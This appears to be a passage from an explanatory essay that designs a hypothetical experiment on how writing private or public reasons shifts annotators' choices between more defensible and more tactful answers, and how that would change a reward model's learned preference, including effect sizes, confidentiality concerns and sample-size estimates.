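In a hypothetical experiment, a developer prepares pairs of answers to personal questions. In each pair, one answer is easier to defend, because it is more complete and cites sources, and the other is more tactful. A separate group of people can rate beforehand which answer is easier to defend, as Simonson's psychology students did for products.

The developer then randomly assigns annotators to three groups, all of whom read the answers, write for five minutes and then choose.

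- The first group writes about something unrelated, such as their route to work, and gives no reasons.
- The second group writes reasons for and against each answer on paper, and throws the paper away.
- The third group writes the same kind of reasons, knowing that other annotators will see them with the writer's name and choice and will ask questions about them.

A month later, everyone chooses again between the same answers, confidentially and without writing anything. The table shows the share who choose the answer that is easier to defend, with two possible results for the later session.

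| Group | First session | A month later, result 1 | A month later, result 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No reasons | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Private reasons | 52% | 42% | 42% |
| Public reasons | 60% | 42% | 50% |

In the first session, writing reasons accounts for 52 − 40 = 12 percentage points, and the audience for another 60 − 52 = 8. Without the second group, all 20 points would seem to come from the audience. Promising annotators anonymity would remove at most 8 points here, and the answer that is easier to defend would still win.

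The same figures give the gap in scores that a reward model would learn from these choices. With no reasons, the gap is 0.41 in favour of the tactful answer. With private reasons, it is 0.08 in favour of the other answer, and with public reasons it is 0.41 in favour of that other answer. Writing reasons would therefore be enough to reverse the preference the language model learns, and having an audience would make the reversed preference much stronger.

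In both versions of the later session, most of the effect of private writing has faded, as Wilson and colleagues believe happened with the posters. In result 1, the audience effect is also gone. In result 2, all 8 points of the audience effect remain even though nobody is listening any more, as the commitment route predicts for people who have defended their reasons to others.

Result 1 could mean that the third group changed only the choices they reported, or that the audience changed their thinking for a while. The developer could find out which by promising half of the third group confidentiality just before they choose. A share of 52% in that half would suggest that only their reports had changed, while 60% would suggest that their thinking had.

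The promise of privacy needs care because paid annotators always have an audience in the company that decides whether to pay and rehire them. Wu, for example, recruited only people whose earlier work had a 95% approval rate. Annotators in the first two groups may therefore choose whatever they think the company wants. This wouldn't spoil the comparison if it affected all the groups equally, but the 40% figure would not be purely private. The developer could reduce the problem by paying everyone in advance and recording only each group's totals, but it would then have to match the two sessions using codes that annotators make up themselves.

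The experiment would also have to be fairly large. If each person made one choice, each group would need about 600 people for an 80% chance of detecting an 8-point effect of the audience, and more if the developer split the third group or if many people failed to return. The experiment would need fewer people if each judged several pairs, but doubling the pairs would not halve the number of people, because one person's choices tend to resemble each other. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people for its exercise in 2025, so a large AI company could run a test with 1,800 across the three groups.
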